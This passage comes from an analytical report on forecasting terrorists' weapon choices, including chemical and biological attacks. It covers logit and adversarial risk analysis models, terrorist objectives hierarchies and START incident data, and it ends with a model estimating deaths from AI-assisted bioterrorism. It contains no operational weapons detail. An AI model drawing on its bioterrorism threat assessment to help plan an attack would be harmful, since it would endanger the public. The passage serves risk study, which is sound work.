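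Suppose the analyst replaces "conventional" with "car bomb" and "truck bomb", each with a utility of 13. The combined share of bombings rises from 89.0% to 94.2%, and cyber falls from 9.9% to 5.2%, even though the group has gained no new ability.

With "no attack" on the list, the money-seeker chooses cyber 99.2% of the time. If the authorities then close off the cyber route completely, the logit model spreads that 99.2% over the remaining options, which rise to 66.5% for no attack, 24.5% for a bombing and 9.0% for a biological attack. The last figure is implausible because a fraudster would gain nothing from a successful biological attack. Even with a λ that produces sensible variation between close options, the model can predict implausible behaviour once the good options are gone.

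An analyst can reduce the problem with a nested logit, which groups similar routes and treats attackers as switching mainly within a group. The analyst can also model people with different aims separately and drop the routes each kind of person would never consider. Both methods require further judgements about attackers.

### Probability in proportion to utility

An early model of terrorism used a different choice rule. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, proposed a way to rank threats to the United States and measures against them. US analysts first estimate, for each group and weapon, the chance of success as the group sees it and the utility of success to the group. In the simplest illustration, this utility is the sum of three scores from 1 to 10, for symbolism, destruction and political destabilisation.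 Multiplying the chance by the utility gives the expected utility, and the probability that the group picks a weapon is

P(weapon) = expected utility of that weapon / sum of the expected utilities of all weapons

The analysts then multiply by the probability that the group intends to attack at all in the period, by their own estimate of the chance of success, and by the harm to the United States. Paté-Cornell and Guikema illustrate this with two groups, Islamic fundamentalists with a 40% chance of intending an attack and disgruntled Americans with a 10% chance. They stress that the figures are fictitious.

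| Weapon | Expected utility to the fundamentalist group | Probability that this group picks it | Harm if successful | Expected harm from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | 0.27 | 1% | 10,000 | 20 |
| Smallpox | 8.3 | 31% | 100 | 8.6 |
| Repeated conventional attacks | 12.2 | 47% | 10 | 2.1 |
| Dirty bomb | 5.6 | 21% | 10 | 0.18 |

Conventional attacks are the most likely, but the nuclear warhead accounts for about two-thirds of the expected harm. That ranking depends on the 1% probability of the nuclear option, which comes from the choice rule. If the group always took its best option, that probability would be zero.

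The ratio rule works here because all the scores are positive and the model subtracts no costs. The three invented routes have utilities of −9, 2 and 13, which add up to 6, so the rule would give the biological attack a probability of −150% and the bombing 217%. Adding 10 to every utility makes them all positive and gives probabilities of 3%, 33% and 64%. Adding 100 instead gives 30%, 33% and 37%. In decision theory the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so a rule whose results depend on it needs a reason for the zero chosen. The logit rule gives the same probabilities wherever the zero is set, but it depends on λ, which is unknown.

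Rios and Rios Insua argue in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* that the probability of an attacker choosing an option should not be proportional to its utility, because an attacker who maximises expected utility would certainly choose the best option. Paté-Cornell and Guikema, whose rule makes the two proportional, had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that the United States could give the best option a probability of one if it knew the terrorists' utilities for certain, and that their rule to some degree reflects its uncertainty. If uncertainty is the reason for spreading probability across the options, the spread should depend on how uncertain the analysts are, but the rule produces the same spread whether they are nearly certain or almost ignorant.

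The analysts also set the probability of intent as a separate input. If the group came to believe that every weapon was half as likely to succeed, the shares would stay the same, and so would the total number of attempts unless someone revised the intent figure by hand. Paté-Cornell and Guikema recommend updating the whole model after each period, as both sides observe each other and adapt, but they give no numerical example.

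### Decisions instead of chance events

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) presents a model of bioterrorism in which the defender invests in protection, the attacker then chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance determines whether the attacker carries out the plan, whether the authorities detect it, and how much harm it does. An analyst solves such a model backwards, averaging over the outcomes at each chance event and taking the best option for whoever is deciding at each decision.

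In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), Parnell argued that the conventional method, which treats an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards, can change the risk ranking and may underestimate the risk. An example with three invented biological agents illustrates how this can happen.

| Agent | Expected deaths if attempted | Experts' probability that terrorists choose it | Expected deaths, with the choice as a chance event |
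|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| B | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| C | 300 | 40% | 120 |

The conventional analysis ranks the agents B, C, A and puts the total at 420 deaths per attack. An attacker who knows these figures and wants to kill as many people as possible will choose A and cause 1,000 deaths. The conventional total can never be too high for this attacker, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. It can be too high for an attacker who prefers whichever agent is easiest to produce, since the true figure is 300 if that agent is C.

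The two methods also give different answers about where to spend money. Suppose the defender can afford either a vaccine that cuts the toll from A to 200 or a treatment that cuts the toll from B to 200. On the conventional analysis, the treatment is better because it saves 100 lives per attack and the vaccine saves 80. If the attacker seeks the most deaths, the treatment saves nobody, because he would use A anyway. The vaccine saves 600 lives, rather than the full 800 it cuts from A's toll, because he switches to B, which is also deadly.

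*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* presents a related model, MXM, which divides a limited biodefence budget to minimise the greatest risk that an attacker could then impose. This is a sensible, cautious way to spend money, but it may not predict what attackers will do because, as the Department of Homeland Security objected in 2008, terrorists may not know which attack would do the most damage.

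According to Newswise, Parnell and his co-authors claimed that their approach doesn't require a major research programme on adversaries. That is true only because the model assumes the attacker's goal. They still saw a role for probabilistic risk assessment in estimating adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks, so they mainly disputed how it treats the attacker's decisions.

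### Adversarial risk analysis

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender works through the attacker's decision using probability distributions for the attacker's beliefs and values that she doesn't know. This gives her a probability distribution over his choices.

The standard approach to such conflicts is game theory, in which the analyst usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could gain by changing only its own. To find one, the analyst normally assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and probabilities and knows that the other knows its own. In more elaborate versions, each side can have private information, but the analyst still assumes that both start from the same probabilities for what that information might be. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for counterterrorism, where both sides hide their aims and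 beliefs.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them. They also say that game theory tends to recommend expensive defences because it assumes the opponent will do the most damage possible. They concede that none of these criticisms is decisive and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

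Rios and Rios Insua illustrate their method with a choice about air marshals. The Department of Homeland Security must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists must decide whether to try to hijack one without knowing what the department chose. The department starts with its own side of the problem, estimating that a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without, and assigning a utility to each outcome.

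| | Marshals | No marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking succeeds | 0 | 10 |
| No successful hijacking | 80 | 100 |

The best outcome is no marshals and no hijacking, since marshals are expensive. If q is the probability of a hijacking attempt, the expected utility in this example is 80 − 8q with marshals and 100 − 72q without. Marshals are the better choice if q is above about 31%.

To estimate q, the department puts itself in the terrorists' place. It thinks there is an 80% chance it faces one class of attacker and a 20% chance it faces another. It believes attackers in the first class value a successful hijacking at 50 to 100, most likely close to 100, and not trying at 0 to 50, most likely close to 0. It believes they put their chance of success at 0 to 50% if there are marshals and 50% to 100% if there are none.

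A computer then draws one value from each range and finds the terrorists' best choice. Suppose it draws a value of 90 for success, 10 for not trying, and success chances of 20% with marshals and 80% without, and the terrorists think there is a 50% chance of marshals. Their overall chance of success is then 50%, so hijacking is worth 90 × 0.5 = 45 to them, and they try. In another draw, success is worth 60, not trying is worth 25, the success chances are 10% and 60%, and they think there is an 80% chance of marshals. Their overall chance of success is 20%, so hijacking is worth 60 × 0.2 = 12, and they don't try. The computer repeats this thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, and the share of draws in which they try is the department's estimate of q.

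Every simulated attacker takes his best option, so the spread in their choices comes entirely from what the department doesn't know. A better-informed department therefore gets a narrower spread, which answers the objection to Paté-Cornell and Guikema's rule.

The terrorists' guess about the marshals is harder to model. It depends on how they think the department will decide, which depends on what they think the department expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua continue this reasoning only as far as the defender has information, then use a direct guess. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

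In the marshals example, the defender can skip this reasoning. Even if the first class of terrorists expected with certainty to meet marshals, the ranges above imply that they would still try in about 60% of draws. That class makes up 80% of the threat, so q is at least 48% and marshals are the better choice whatever the terrorists expect. Checking for such shortcuts first could save an analyst much speculation.

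The same approach works for the three invented routes. With the other numbers fixed, the group prefers the biological attack to the bombing only if it puts its chance of success above 23%. If the defender thinks there is a 5% probability that the group is that confident, she should give the biological route a 5% probability. She then has to judge how likely attackers are to overestimate their chance of success, rather than how random their choices are, which λ was supposed to measure.

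Banks and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty in such an analysis: the outcome, even when both sides' choices are known; the opponent's values, beliefs and resources; and how the opponent makes decisions. The marshals example covers only the first two, since it assumes that all terrorists maximise expected utility. A defender who doubts this assumption can give some weight to attackers who follow other decision rules.

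### A rival with a botnet

Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, applied the method to a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff, using simplified and disguised data. The company's only competitor may try to take its customers by flooding its website with traffic from many hijacked computers (a distributed denial-of-service attack). The competitor can see which protection the company has bought before he chooses how many attacks to attempt, from 0 to 30, so he doesn't have to guess what the company will do.

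For each level of protection, the analysts drew 1,000 sets of beliefs and attitudes to risk for the competitor and recorded the number of attempts that suited him best. The level of protection is the amount of traffic it can absorb, in gigabits per second (Gbps). The middle column below follows from the company's own assumptions about attack strength.

| Protection | Chance that an attempt takes the site down | Attempts chosen in the simulation |
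|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18 to 30 |
| 2 Gbps | 95% | 18 to 30 |
| 5 Gbps | 44% | 12 to 30 |
| 10 Gbps | 3% | 1 to 30 |
| 1,000 Gbps | almost 0% | 0 |

Moderate protection makes attacks less effective but never completely deters the competitor. Only the largest package, which costs €12,000, deters it completely, and that package is part of the best combination of security and insurance that the analysts found. An analyst who used a fixed probability of attack would have missed the benefit of deterrence.

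The row for 10 Gbps looks doubtful, however. On the paper's central figures, a successful attempt takes the site down for about four hours and wins the competitor roughly €40,000 in business. If only 3% of attempts succeed, the expected gain from each is about €1,200. Each attempt costs €792 to launch and carries a 0.2% chance of exposure, which would cost him about €2.4 million, so the expected cost is around €5,650. A competitor who cared only about average profit would not attack, yet the simulated one attacked in every run, probably because the analysts assumed he has a strong taste for gambles. The range of values they used for this taste doesn't include an attacker who is neutral or cautious about risk.

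A distribution can seem to represent uncertainty fairly and still leave out the most plausible attacker. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend testing whether the best defence changes when the inputs change, especially because many inputs are judgements and the top options in their case scored almost the same.

### What the analyst has to supply

All these models require the consequences of each attack and its true chance of success as inputs. They differ in their other inputs and in what is most likely to make their results wrong.

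| Model | Further inputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best option | The attacker's values, costs and perceived chances | Small errors can reverse the forecast |
| Logit | The same, plus λ and a value for not attacking | Rare options depend on λ, and similar options distort the shares |
| Paté-Cornell and Guikema | Perceived chances, positive utility scores and a probability of intent | The answer depends on where the utility scale starts |
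| Parnell and colleagues | The attacker's goal and the defender's options before and after an attack | The attacker may want something else |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Distributions for the attacker's values and beliefs, and his way of deciding | The distributions may leave out the real attacker |

Banks and colleagues say that the probability of the opponent's action is the hardest input to obtain in practice. If specialists know little about a group's aims, adversarial risk analysis turns several guesses into a precise-looking figure.

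Every attacker-choice model gives a probability of zero to any option missing from its list. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* points out that, besides changing weapons or targets, attackers may hide from a defence, attack it directly or put up with its effects. An analyst who lists only weapons will miss these responses, however carefully she estimates the utilities.

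The published examples show that the calculations can be done, but give little evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Paté-Cornell and Guikema invented their numbers, Parnell and his co-authors used notional data, and the marshals example is only illustrative. The Spanish company was real, but the paper doesn't compare the predicted attacks with any that the company suffered.

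## What terrorists say they want and which weapons they use

Most published attacker-choice models either use made-up values for the attacker or assume that he wants to do as much damage as possible. Several decision analysts have instead tried to base these values on terrorists' own words. Other researchers have counted the weapons that terrorists use, which makes it possible to check how well the stated aims predict behaviour.

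### Objectives from speeches and writings

Decision analysts usually identify people's objectives by interviewing them. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2010) couldn't interview al-Qaeda's leaders, so in *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of Terrorists* they extracted the organisation's objectives from its members' writings and speeches, most of them from 1998 to 2008. They arranged the objectives in an objectives hierarchy with three levels. Means objectives guide day-to-day actions, fundamental objectives guide medium- and long-term actions, and strategic objectives guide all decisions that lead to the end goals.

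One of al-Qaeda's few strategic objectives was to incite Muslims to attack the enemies of Islam, according to *Listening in on terrorist plans*, a summary of the study. Al-Qaeda probably needed mass support among Muslims to achieve this. An attack that killed many Muslims might therefore advance one objective while damaging another.

*Comparative Analysis of Terrorists' Objectives Hierarchies* (Siebert and von Winterfeldt, 2020) applied the same method to Al-Qaeda, the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. All three want to destroy Israel, expel Western powers from the Middle East and become a leader of the Islamic world, but their other objectives differ.

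| Group | Objectives that set it apart |
|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda | Large-scale attacks in the West |
| ISIL | A caliphate in Iraq and Syria, and renewed power for Sunni Islam |
| Hezbollah | A Palestinian state, and continued support from Iran and Syria |

In all three cases, the objectives went far beyond killing and terrorising non-Muslims. This counts against models that equate the attacker's gain with the defender's loss. A group that governs territory or depends on a foreign sponsor has much to lose from an attack that provokes massive retaliation.

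Leaders and followers may also want different things. *Identifying and Structuring the Objectives of the Islamic State* draws on interviews and presentations by 59 experts, and on leaders' speeches and internet sources. The leaders wanted to establish, govern and expand a caliphate, while the followers sought humanitarian, religious and personal fulfilment. The researchers judged the two sets of objectives to be closely aligned, but they found many more personal objectives in their internet search than the experts had mentioned. An analyst modelling a follower who acts on his own would need to include these.

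Even a complete list of a terrorist group's objectives does not determine which attacks it will choose. *Exploring Terrorist Targeting Preferences* (Libicki, Chalk and Sisson, 2007) sets out four hypotheses about how al-Qaeda's attacks were supposed to serve its aims. Two of them share the same final goal but suggest different targets. One is that al-Qaeda wants casualties in order to frighten the United States into changing its policies, which suggests attacks on crowds. The other is that it wants to damage the American economy, which suggests attacks on ports or refineries.

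Public statements can also be propaganda. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction to defend Muslims was a religious duty, and an ISIL publication later claimed that the group could smuggle a nuclear weapon into the United States. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, note that such claims are useful as messages. They can frighten enemies and attract recruits even if the group does not plan to act on them.

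### From a list to numbers

To use an objectives hierarchy in a choice model, the analyst scores each attack on each objective, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, and gives each objective a weight. The value of a successful attack is then

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a score, each w is a weight, and the weights add up to one.

A common way to find the weights is to imagine an attack with the worst result on every objective and ask which result the attacker would most like to improve. That objective gets 100 points, and the others get points relative to it. Suppose harm to the enemy gets 100, keeping supporters gets 60 and media attention gets 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These points and the scores below are invented.

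| | Biological attack | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the enemy | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Keeping supporters | 0 | 0.8 |
| Media attention | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Value with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2** | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| **Value with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2** | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Two groups could have and publicly state the same three objectives but rank the attacks in opposite orders because they weight the objectives differently. Speakers seldom say how much of one objective they would give up for another, so the analyst has to get the weights from another source.

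### Experts who answer for the attacker

In 2009, Heather Rosoff and Richard John proposed getting an attacker's objectives, weights, scores and attitude to risk from a proxy. An expert studies the group and then answers the analyst's questions as if he were the attacker. Where he is unsure, he can give a range, and a computer can sample from the ranges, as in adversarial risk analysis.

*Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries* (John and Rosoff, 2014) was the first published test of such proxies. It compared two proxies with real members of the groups they represented, which were animal rights organisations that use civil disobedience, not terrorist groups. Each proxy was a research assistant who had learned about the group from its publications and websites, without talking to anyone in it.

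For the first group, one of the researchers separately interviewed an employee. The assistant listed ten fundamental objectives and the employee listed six, but they covered much the same concerns. Both gave media attention the most weight, 18% for the assistant and 41% for the employee. Four kinds of campaign appeared on both lists. The two sets of utilities for them had a correlation of 0.81, which could easily be due to chance with only four campaigns.

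For the second group, a representative accepted the assistant's objectives and scores and supplied only his own weights and attitude to risk. The two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.59. The same campaign ranked first of seven in both models, but the rankings of the other six had little in common. Some of the agreement arose because both models used the assistant's scores.

In both cases the proxy underestimated how much the group cared about media attention. John and Rosoff suspect this is common, since a political group is unlikely to advertise publicity as one of its main goals. They also point out that one employee doesn't speak for a whole organisation, so the proxy's answers might sometimes be closer than the employee's to the group's average view.

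These results are only mildly encouraging for predicting terrorists' choice of weapons. A proxy who correctly names the attacker's favourite weapon may be good enough for predicting bombings. But most of the expected deaths may come from an option near the bottom of the attacker's list, where the second proxy did badly.

### Priorities that change

Weights may not stay the same for long. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller (2015), in *In the Opponent's Shoes*, criticise attacker models for treating a group's values as fixed, when a new leader or an attack on the group could change them. *Modeling State-Dependent Priorities of Malicious Agents* presents a framework in which outside events change the weights and a simulation tracks those events. In the invented example above, a group might normally give most weight to its supporters and prefer bombing. After an air strike kills its leader, it might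 give most weight to harming the enemy and prefer the biological attack, although neither weapon has become easier to use.

Emotions could also affect how attackers estimate probabilities. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller suggest that angry planners will overestimate their chance of success and take more risks, while frightened operatives carrying out the attack will do the opposite. They found no direct evidence on how accurately terrorists estimate their chances, so they rely on research about other people. Their advice is plausible, but an analyst who follows it has to guess more numbers, including an estimate of the planners' anger.

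### Guns and bombs

Most terrorists use ordinary weapons. Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, drew a random sample of 5,000 attacks from a database of just over 22,000 between 1980 and 2005, leaving out those where the weapon was unknown. Explosives and firearms dominated, and unconventional weapons were rare. Among attacks with fire where the type of device could be determined, thrown firebombs outnumbered more sophisticated devices by almost nine to one. Before 1998, the database covers only international attacks, so 61% of the sample comes from 2001 to 2005, and the sample describes that period better than the 1980s.

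The choice between guns and bombs seems to depend partly on what groups want. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017) studied more than 350 terrorist organisations. They expected small groups to avoid guns, because a gunman is more exposed than a bomber and a small group can't easily replace him. They also expected groups that want to keep social order to need guns. They found that both goals and size affected the choice, but militias and groups with aims beyond national borders didn't fit the theory. The second exception matters for anyone worried about mass-casualty attacks, because al-Qaeda and ISIL have aims beyond national borders.

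de la Calle and Sanchez Cuenca (2015), in *How Armed Groups Fight*, examine how territorial control relates to the mix of tactics in 122 armed groups. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, look at the scope of a group's aims, and expect groups with limited aims to inflict steady pain until the government gives way. This research supports the basic idea of an attacker-choice model, that aims and constraints influence tactics. But nearly all the variation it explains is between ordinary weapons and tactics, so it provides little help in estimating how much anyone values a biological attack.

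### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots

Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, built a separate database for the rare weapons. It includes plots and attempts to acquire a weapon as well as attacks. Ackerman and Jacome report 517 cases for 1990 to 2016, some involving more than one kind of weapon.

| Kind of weapon | Cases | Share of all cases |
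|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 400 | 77% |
| Biological | 107 | 21% |
| Radiological | 55 | 11% |
| Nuclear | 18 | 3% |

The 107 biological cases average about four a year worldwide, and only 11 of them, all small, happened after the start of 2012. The most common biological weapons were simple toxins, which don't spread from person to person. Ackerman and Jacome found no successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent by anyone other than a state.

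The share of cases involving religious extremists also rose. They account for 31% of all the cases but 71% of those since 2012. Only 38 cases date from the later period, so a few more or fewer would change that percentage noticeably. Even so, an estimate of attackers' values based on the whole record would have described recent attackers badly.

An earlier version of the database, with 458 cases up to 2011, can be used to compare organisations with lone actors, including small cells that belong to no larger group. In START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, lone actors make up 14% of the perpetrators. About 51% of their cases ended in an actual attack, compared with 42% for formal organisations. The likely reason, according to Ackerman and Pinson (2014) in *An Army of One*, is that lone actors' plots were cruder and smaller. Lone actors seemed to fit their ambitions to their capabilities,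 which is consistent with the choice models' assumption that attackers care about their chance of success. It also means that their modest past plots don't show what the same people would have tried with more capability.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the clearest case of a group that wanted weapons of mass destruction. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had what Ackerman and Jacome call an "almost fetishistic affinity" for them. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult experimented with five biological agents and failed with all of them for technical reasons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring more than 1,000. By most accounts the leaders hoped to disrupt a police raid they expected within days.

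A model that assumed the cult valued only deaths or political gains would have missed Asahara's attraction to the weapons themselves. The cult also kept working on biological agents despite repeated failure. Either it valued success so highly that a small chance was enough, or it overestimated its chances, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. It still preferred unconventional weapons, but its lack of ability prevented a biological catastrophe, and it finally settled for attacking with a chemical weapon that it could produce.

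The Aum case proves that such a group can exist. But analysts pay attention to Aum because it was so unusual, so the case is much weaker evidence of how many such groups there are.

### Politics or belonging

Objectives hierarchies rely fairly heavily on terrorists' stated aims, which the political scientist Max Abrahms thinks is a mistake. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), he argues against what he calls the strategic model, in which people turn to terrorism when they expect greater net political gains from it than from the alternatives.

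Abrahms lists seven puzzles for this model, drawing on the records of dozens of organisations since the late 1960s. Terrorist groups often turn down settlements that offer substantial concessions. They continue for years without political success, and invent new goals when the old ones no longer matter. They attack anonymously, so they cannot demand anything in return, and they fight rivals who share their ideology. These actions make little political sense but keep the group in existence. Abrahms concludes that many members mainly want to belong to a close-knit group. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller cite supporting research in which terrorists were ten times more likely to have joined for social bonds than for ideology. The essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* goes further and treats terrorism as a way of socialising or seeking status.

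Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) reply to Abrahms in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* that he rejects the strategic model without enough evidence. They argue that the puzzling behaviour can be strategic given the relationships inside the group, particularly between leaders and the people they depend on. For example, a leader may reject a good settlement to keep followers who would otherwise leave him.

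This reply works, because an analyst can add "keep the group together" to the list of objectives, as Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller recommend, and still calculate expected utility. However, if she adds an objective every time a group does something unexpected, the model will fit any behaviour and so can't predict what the group will do. She would need evidence for each new objective besides the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

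Abrahms's evidence is also better at explaining why people join than how groups choose weapons. Someone who joined to be with his friends may have no say in what the group attacks. In later work, Abrahms reports that operatives further from the leadership were more inclined to attack civilians. If so, an analyst needs to know who makes the decision as well as what the organisation wants.

The dispute may matter less than it seems for biological attacks, because both kinds of group have reason to avoid killing a very large number of people. A group that wants concessions would risk losing its supporters and any chance of negotiation, and a group that exists to give its members companionship would risk reprisals that would destroy it. These reasons do not apply to lone actors, who have no organisation to preserve, or to groups that welcome catastrophe.

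### Imitation, supporters and publicity

Ackerman and Jacome describe most terrorists as conservative and imitative in their choice of weapons. A planner who maximizes expected utility would often choose the same way, because a familiar weapon is more likely to work and takes less effort to learn. But a standard expected-utility model leaves out how another group's success can suddenly change the planner's beliefs. Several jihadist groups quickly took up drones as weapons after others had shown that they worked. Ackerman and Jacome fear that a first successful mass-casualty attack with an unconventional weapon would be imitated in the same way, because it would prove that such an attack is possible. Past attempt rates would then underestimate the rate of future attempts.

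Wright (2017), writing about Northern Ireland, argues that a terrorist group's justification for violence also limits whom it can kill. A group that exceeds those limits may split, or lose money and political support from the community it claims to defend. A contagious disease is a particularly bad weapon for such a group, because nobody can keep it from spreading to that community. These risks may not deter a lone actor with a personal grudge.

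An attacker who wants attention may find a crude biological attack attractive, but he doesn't need one that kills many people. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people, yet Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller cite an estimated cost of $1 billion, along with widespread panic and disruption of the mail. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors' unconventional attacks tended to get better media coverage than those of formal organisations.

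### Other ways of weighing risks

Attackers may also depart from expected utility altogether. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory from experiments on ordinary people's choices. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to avoid risks when they expect gains and accept them when they expect losses.

A terrorist's reference point might be the death toll of a famous earlier attack. Suppose he can choose between an attack that will certainly kill 20 people and a gamble with a 20% chance of killing 90 and an 80% chance of killing nobody. Assume his satisfaction with a gain, or disappointment with a loss, equals the square root of its size. If his reference point is zero, the certain attack is worth √20, or 4.5, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √90, or 1.9, so he chooses the certain attack. If he measures himself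 against an attack that killed 100, both options are losses. The certain attack falls short by 80, which is worth −√80, or −8.9. The gamble is worth −(0.2 × √10 + 0.8 × √100), or −8.6, so he now prefers it, even though it kills 18 people on average rather than 20.

People in these experiments also gave small probabilities too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky estimated that they treated a 1% chance of a gain as if it were about 5.5%, and a 60% chance as if it were about 47%. Applying these weights alone to the earlier three-route example raises the estimated share of biological attacks from 1.1% to about 5%. But the experiments mostly involved sums of money and stated odds, and a group that had learned from its own failures might well weigh a small chance differently.

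Gill's *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk* finds that terrorists of many ideologies continually consider security and risk when they plan and carry out attacks. This supports treating them as people who respond to danger and difficulty, but it doesn't show whether they combine probabilities and values as expected utility theory requires.

### Lack of desire or lack of ability

Biological attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out, or because those who want to can't. The difference matters for judging the risk from AI, because AI could make people more able to carry out an attack without making them more willing.

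Past choices can't separate the two explanations, because a choice model captures only their combined effect. In the three-route example, the biological attack had an expected utility of −9 because the group gave it only a 1% chance of success. At the same cost of 10, a group that put the chance at 50% but valued success at only 2 would also get −9. With the other routes unchanged and λ at 0.2, both groups choose the biological route 1.1% of the time, so we couldn't tell them apart from any record of their choices, however long. Now suppose the attack becomes much easier and both groups know it.

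| | Value of success | Chance of success before | Share choosing it before | Chance of success after | Share choosing it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to, but can't | 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 40% | 96% |
| Could, but hardly wants to | 2 | 50% | 1.1% | 90% | 1.3% |

A database of plots helps somewhat, because it includes people who tried and failed. Ackerman's framework for how terrorists adopt technology has three steps: becoming aware of it, deciding to pursue it and acquiring it. A group that pursues a weapon without acquiring it, as Aum did, has shown that it wanted the weapon but was unable to get it. But a group that never pursues the weapon may have no interest, may consider the effort hopeless, or may never have thought of it. Groups that discuss the idea and drop it leave few traces, which outsiders are unlikely to find.

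Changes in a group's ability provide better evidence. ISIL's forerunners in Iraq had added chlorine to vehicle bombs by 2007. When ISIL began seizing territory and military equipment in 2014, it returned to the idea of a chemical weapons programme and used several agents on the battlefield. This suggests that lack of means had held its forerunners back. But ISIL was also fighting a different kind of war by then, so its reasons for wanting chemical weapons may have grown too. A better test would compare similar groups that gained the ability to make them at different times.

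Many scientists have the training to work with dangerous pathogens, but very few have attacked anyone. One exception, according to investigators, was the US Army scientist Bruce Ivins, whom they blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Some organisations also appear capable but uninterested. Ackerman and Jacome consider Hezbollah much better placed than any Sunni jihadist group to carry out a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons, but see no current motive for it to attack the West in this way. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland built its own mortars, and the FARC rebels in Colombia built submarines in the jungle. Because groups like these could manage long and difficult engineering projects, lack of desire is a more plausible explanation for why they didn't use biological weapons, although skill in building mortars doesn't give a group skill in biology.

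Captured documents and interviews with former members could show which options a group considered and why it rejected them. Those reasons would help separate desire from ability, for example by showing whether the group feared turning its own people against it or couldn't find anyone who knew how to carry out the attack. AI companies' records of user requests could in principle reveal desire earlier, although students and novelists also ask alarming questions.

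On the available evidence, the two explanations seem to apply to different people. Most terrorists have never pursued a biological weapon, and their dependence on supporters and preference for familiar methods are enough to explain why. The few who did mostly lacked the ability to cause mass casualties. An AI model that made the work easier would therefore be most dangerous if this small second group used it.

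The number of people who would join them is harder to estimate. Attempt rates in models of AI-assisted biological attacks need to cover people who want to carry out such an attack but have never been able to. Trained scientists are a poor guide to these people, because scientists have careers to lose and have often gone through years of supervision and security checks. Existing terrorist groups are also a poor guide if the newcomers act alone, because they would have no supporters to offend.

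## Estimating the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, uses a longer version of the product formula to convert the results of AI capability tests into expected deaths. It covers a single scenario, in which a person acting alone, or a group of up to five without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, builds a known virus and releases it to cause an epidemic. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so his estimate covers only part of the biological risk.

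The model multiplies six factors:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Multiplying the first three gives the number of people able to carry out the attack. Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

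He then compares the present risk with a scenario in which an AI model has reached two thresholds and nobody has added safeguards. The first threshold is a randomised trial finding that the model raises the share of STEM graduates who can build a virus of moderate difficulty within three months by ten percentage points. The second is that graduates using the model can write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

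| Factor | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million able people per year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
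| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

These values come from the table in the study's executive summary. That table labels operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the study defines it as the share who succeed, and the calculation uses it that way. For people without biology doctorates, the body's tables also give 26% where the summary gives 33%.

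### People, skill and persistence

Righetti estimates the number of people from education statistics. US universities award about 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. He multiplies this by 25 years, by the 60% of graduates who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the whole world. This gives about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million. His range of 10 to 40 million makes this one of the least uncertain inputs in the model.

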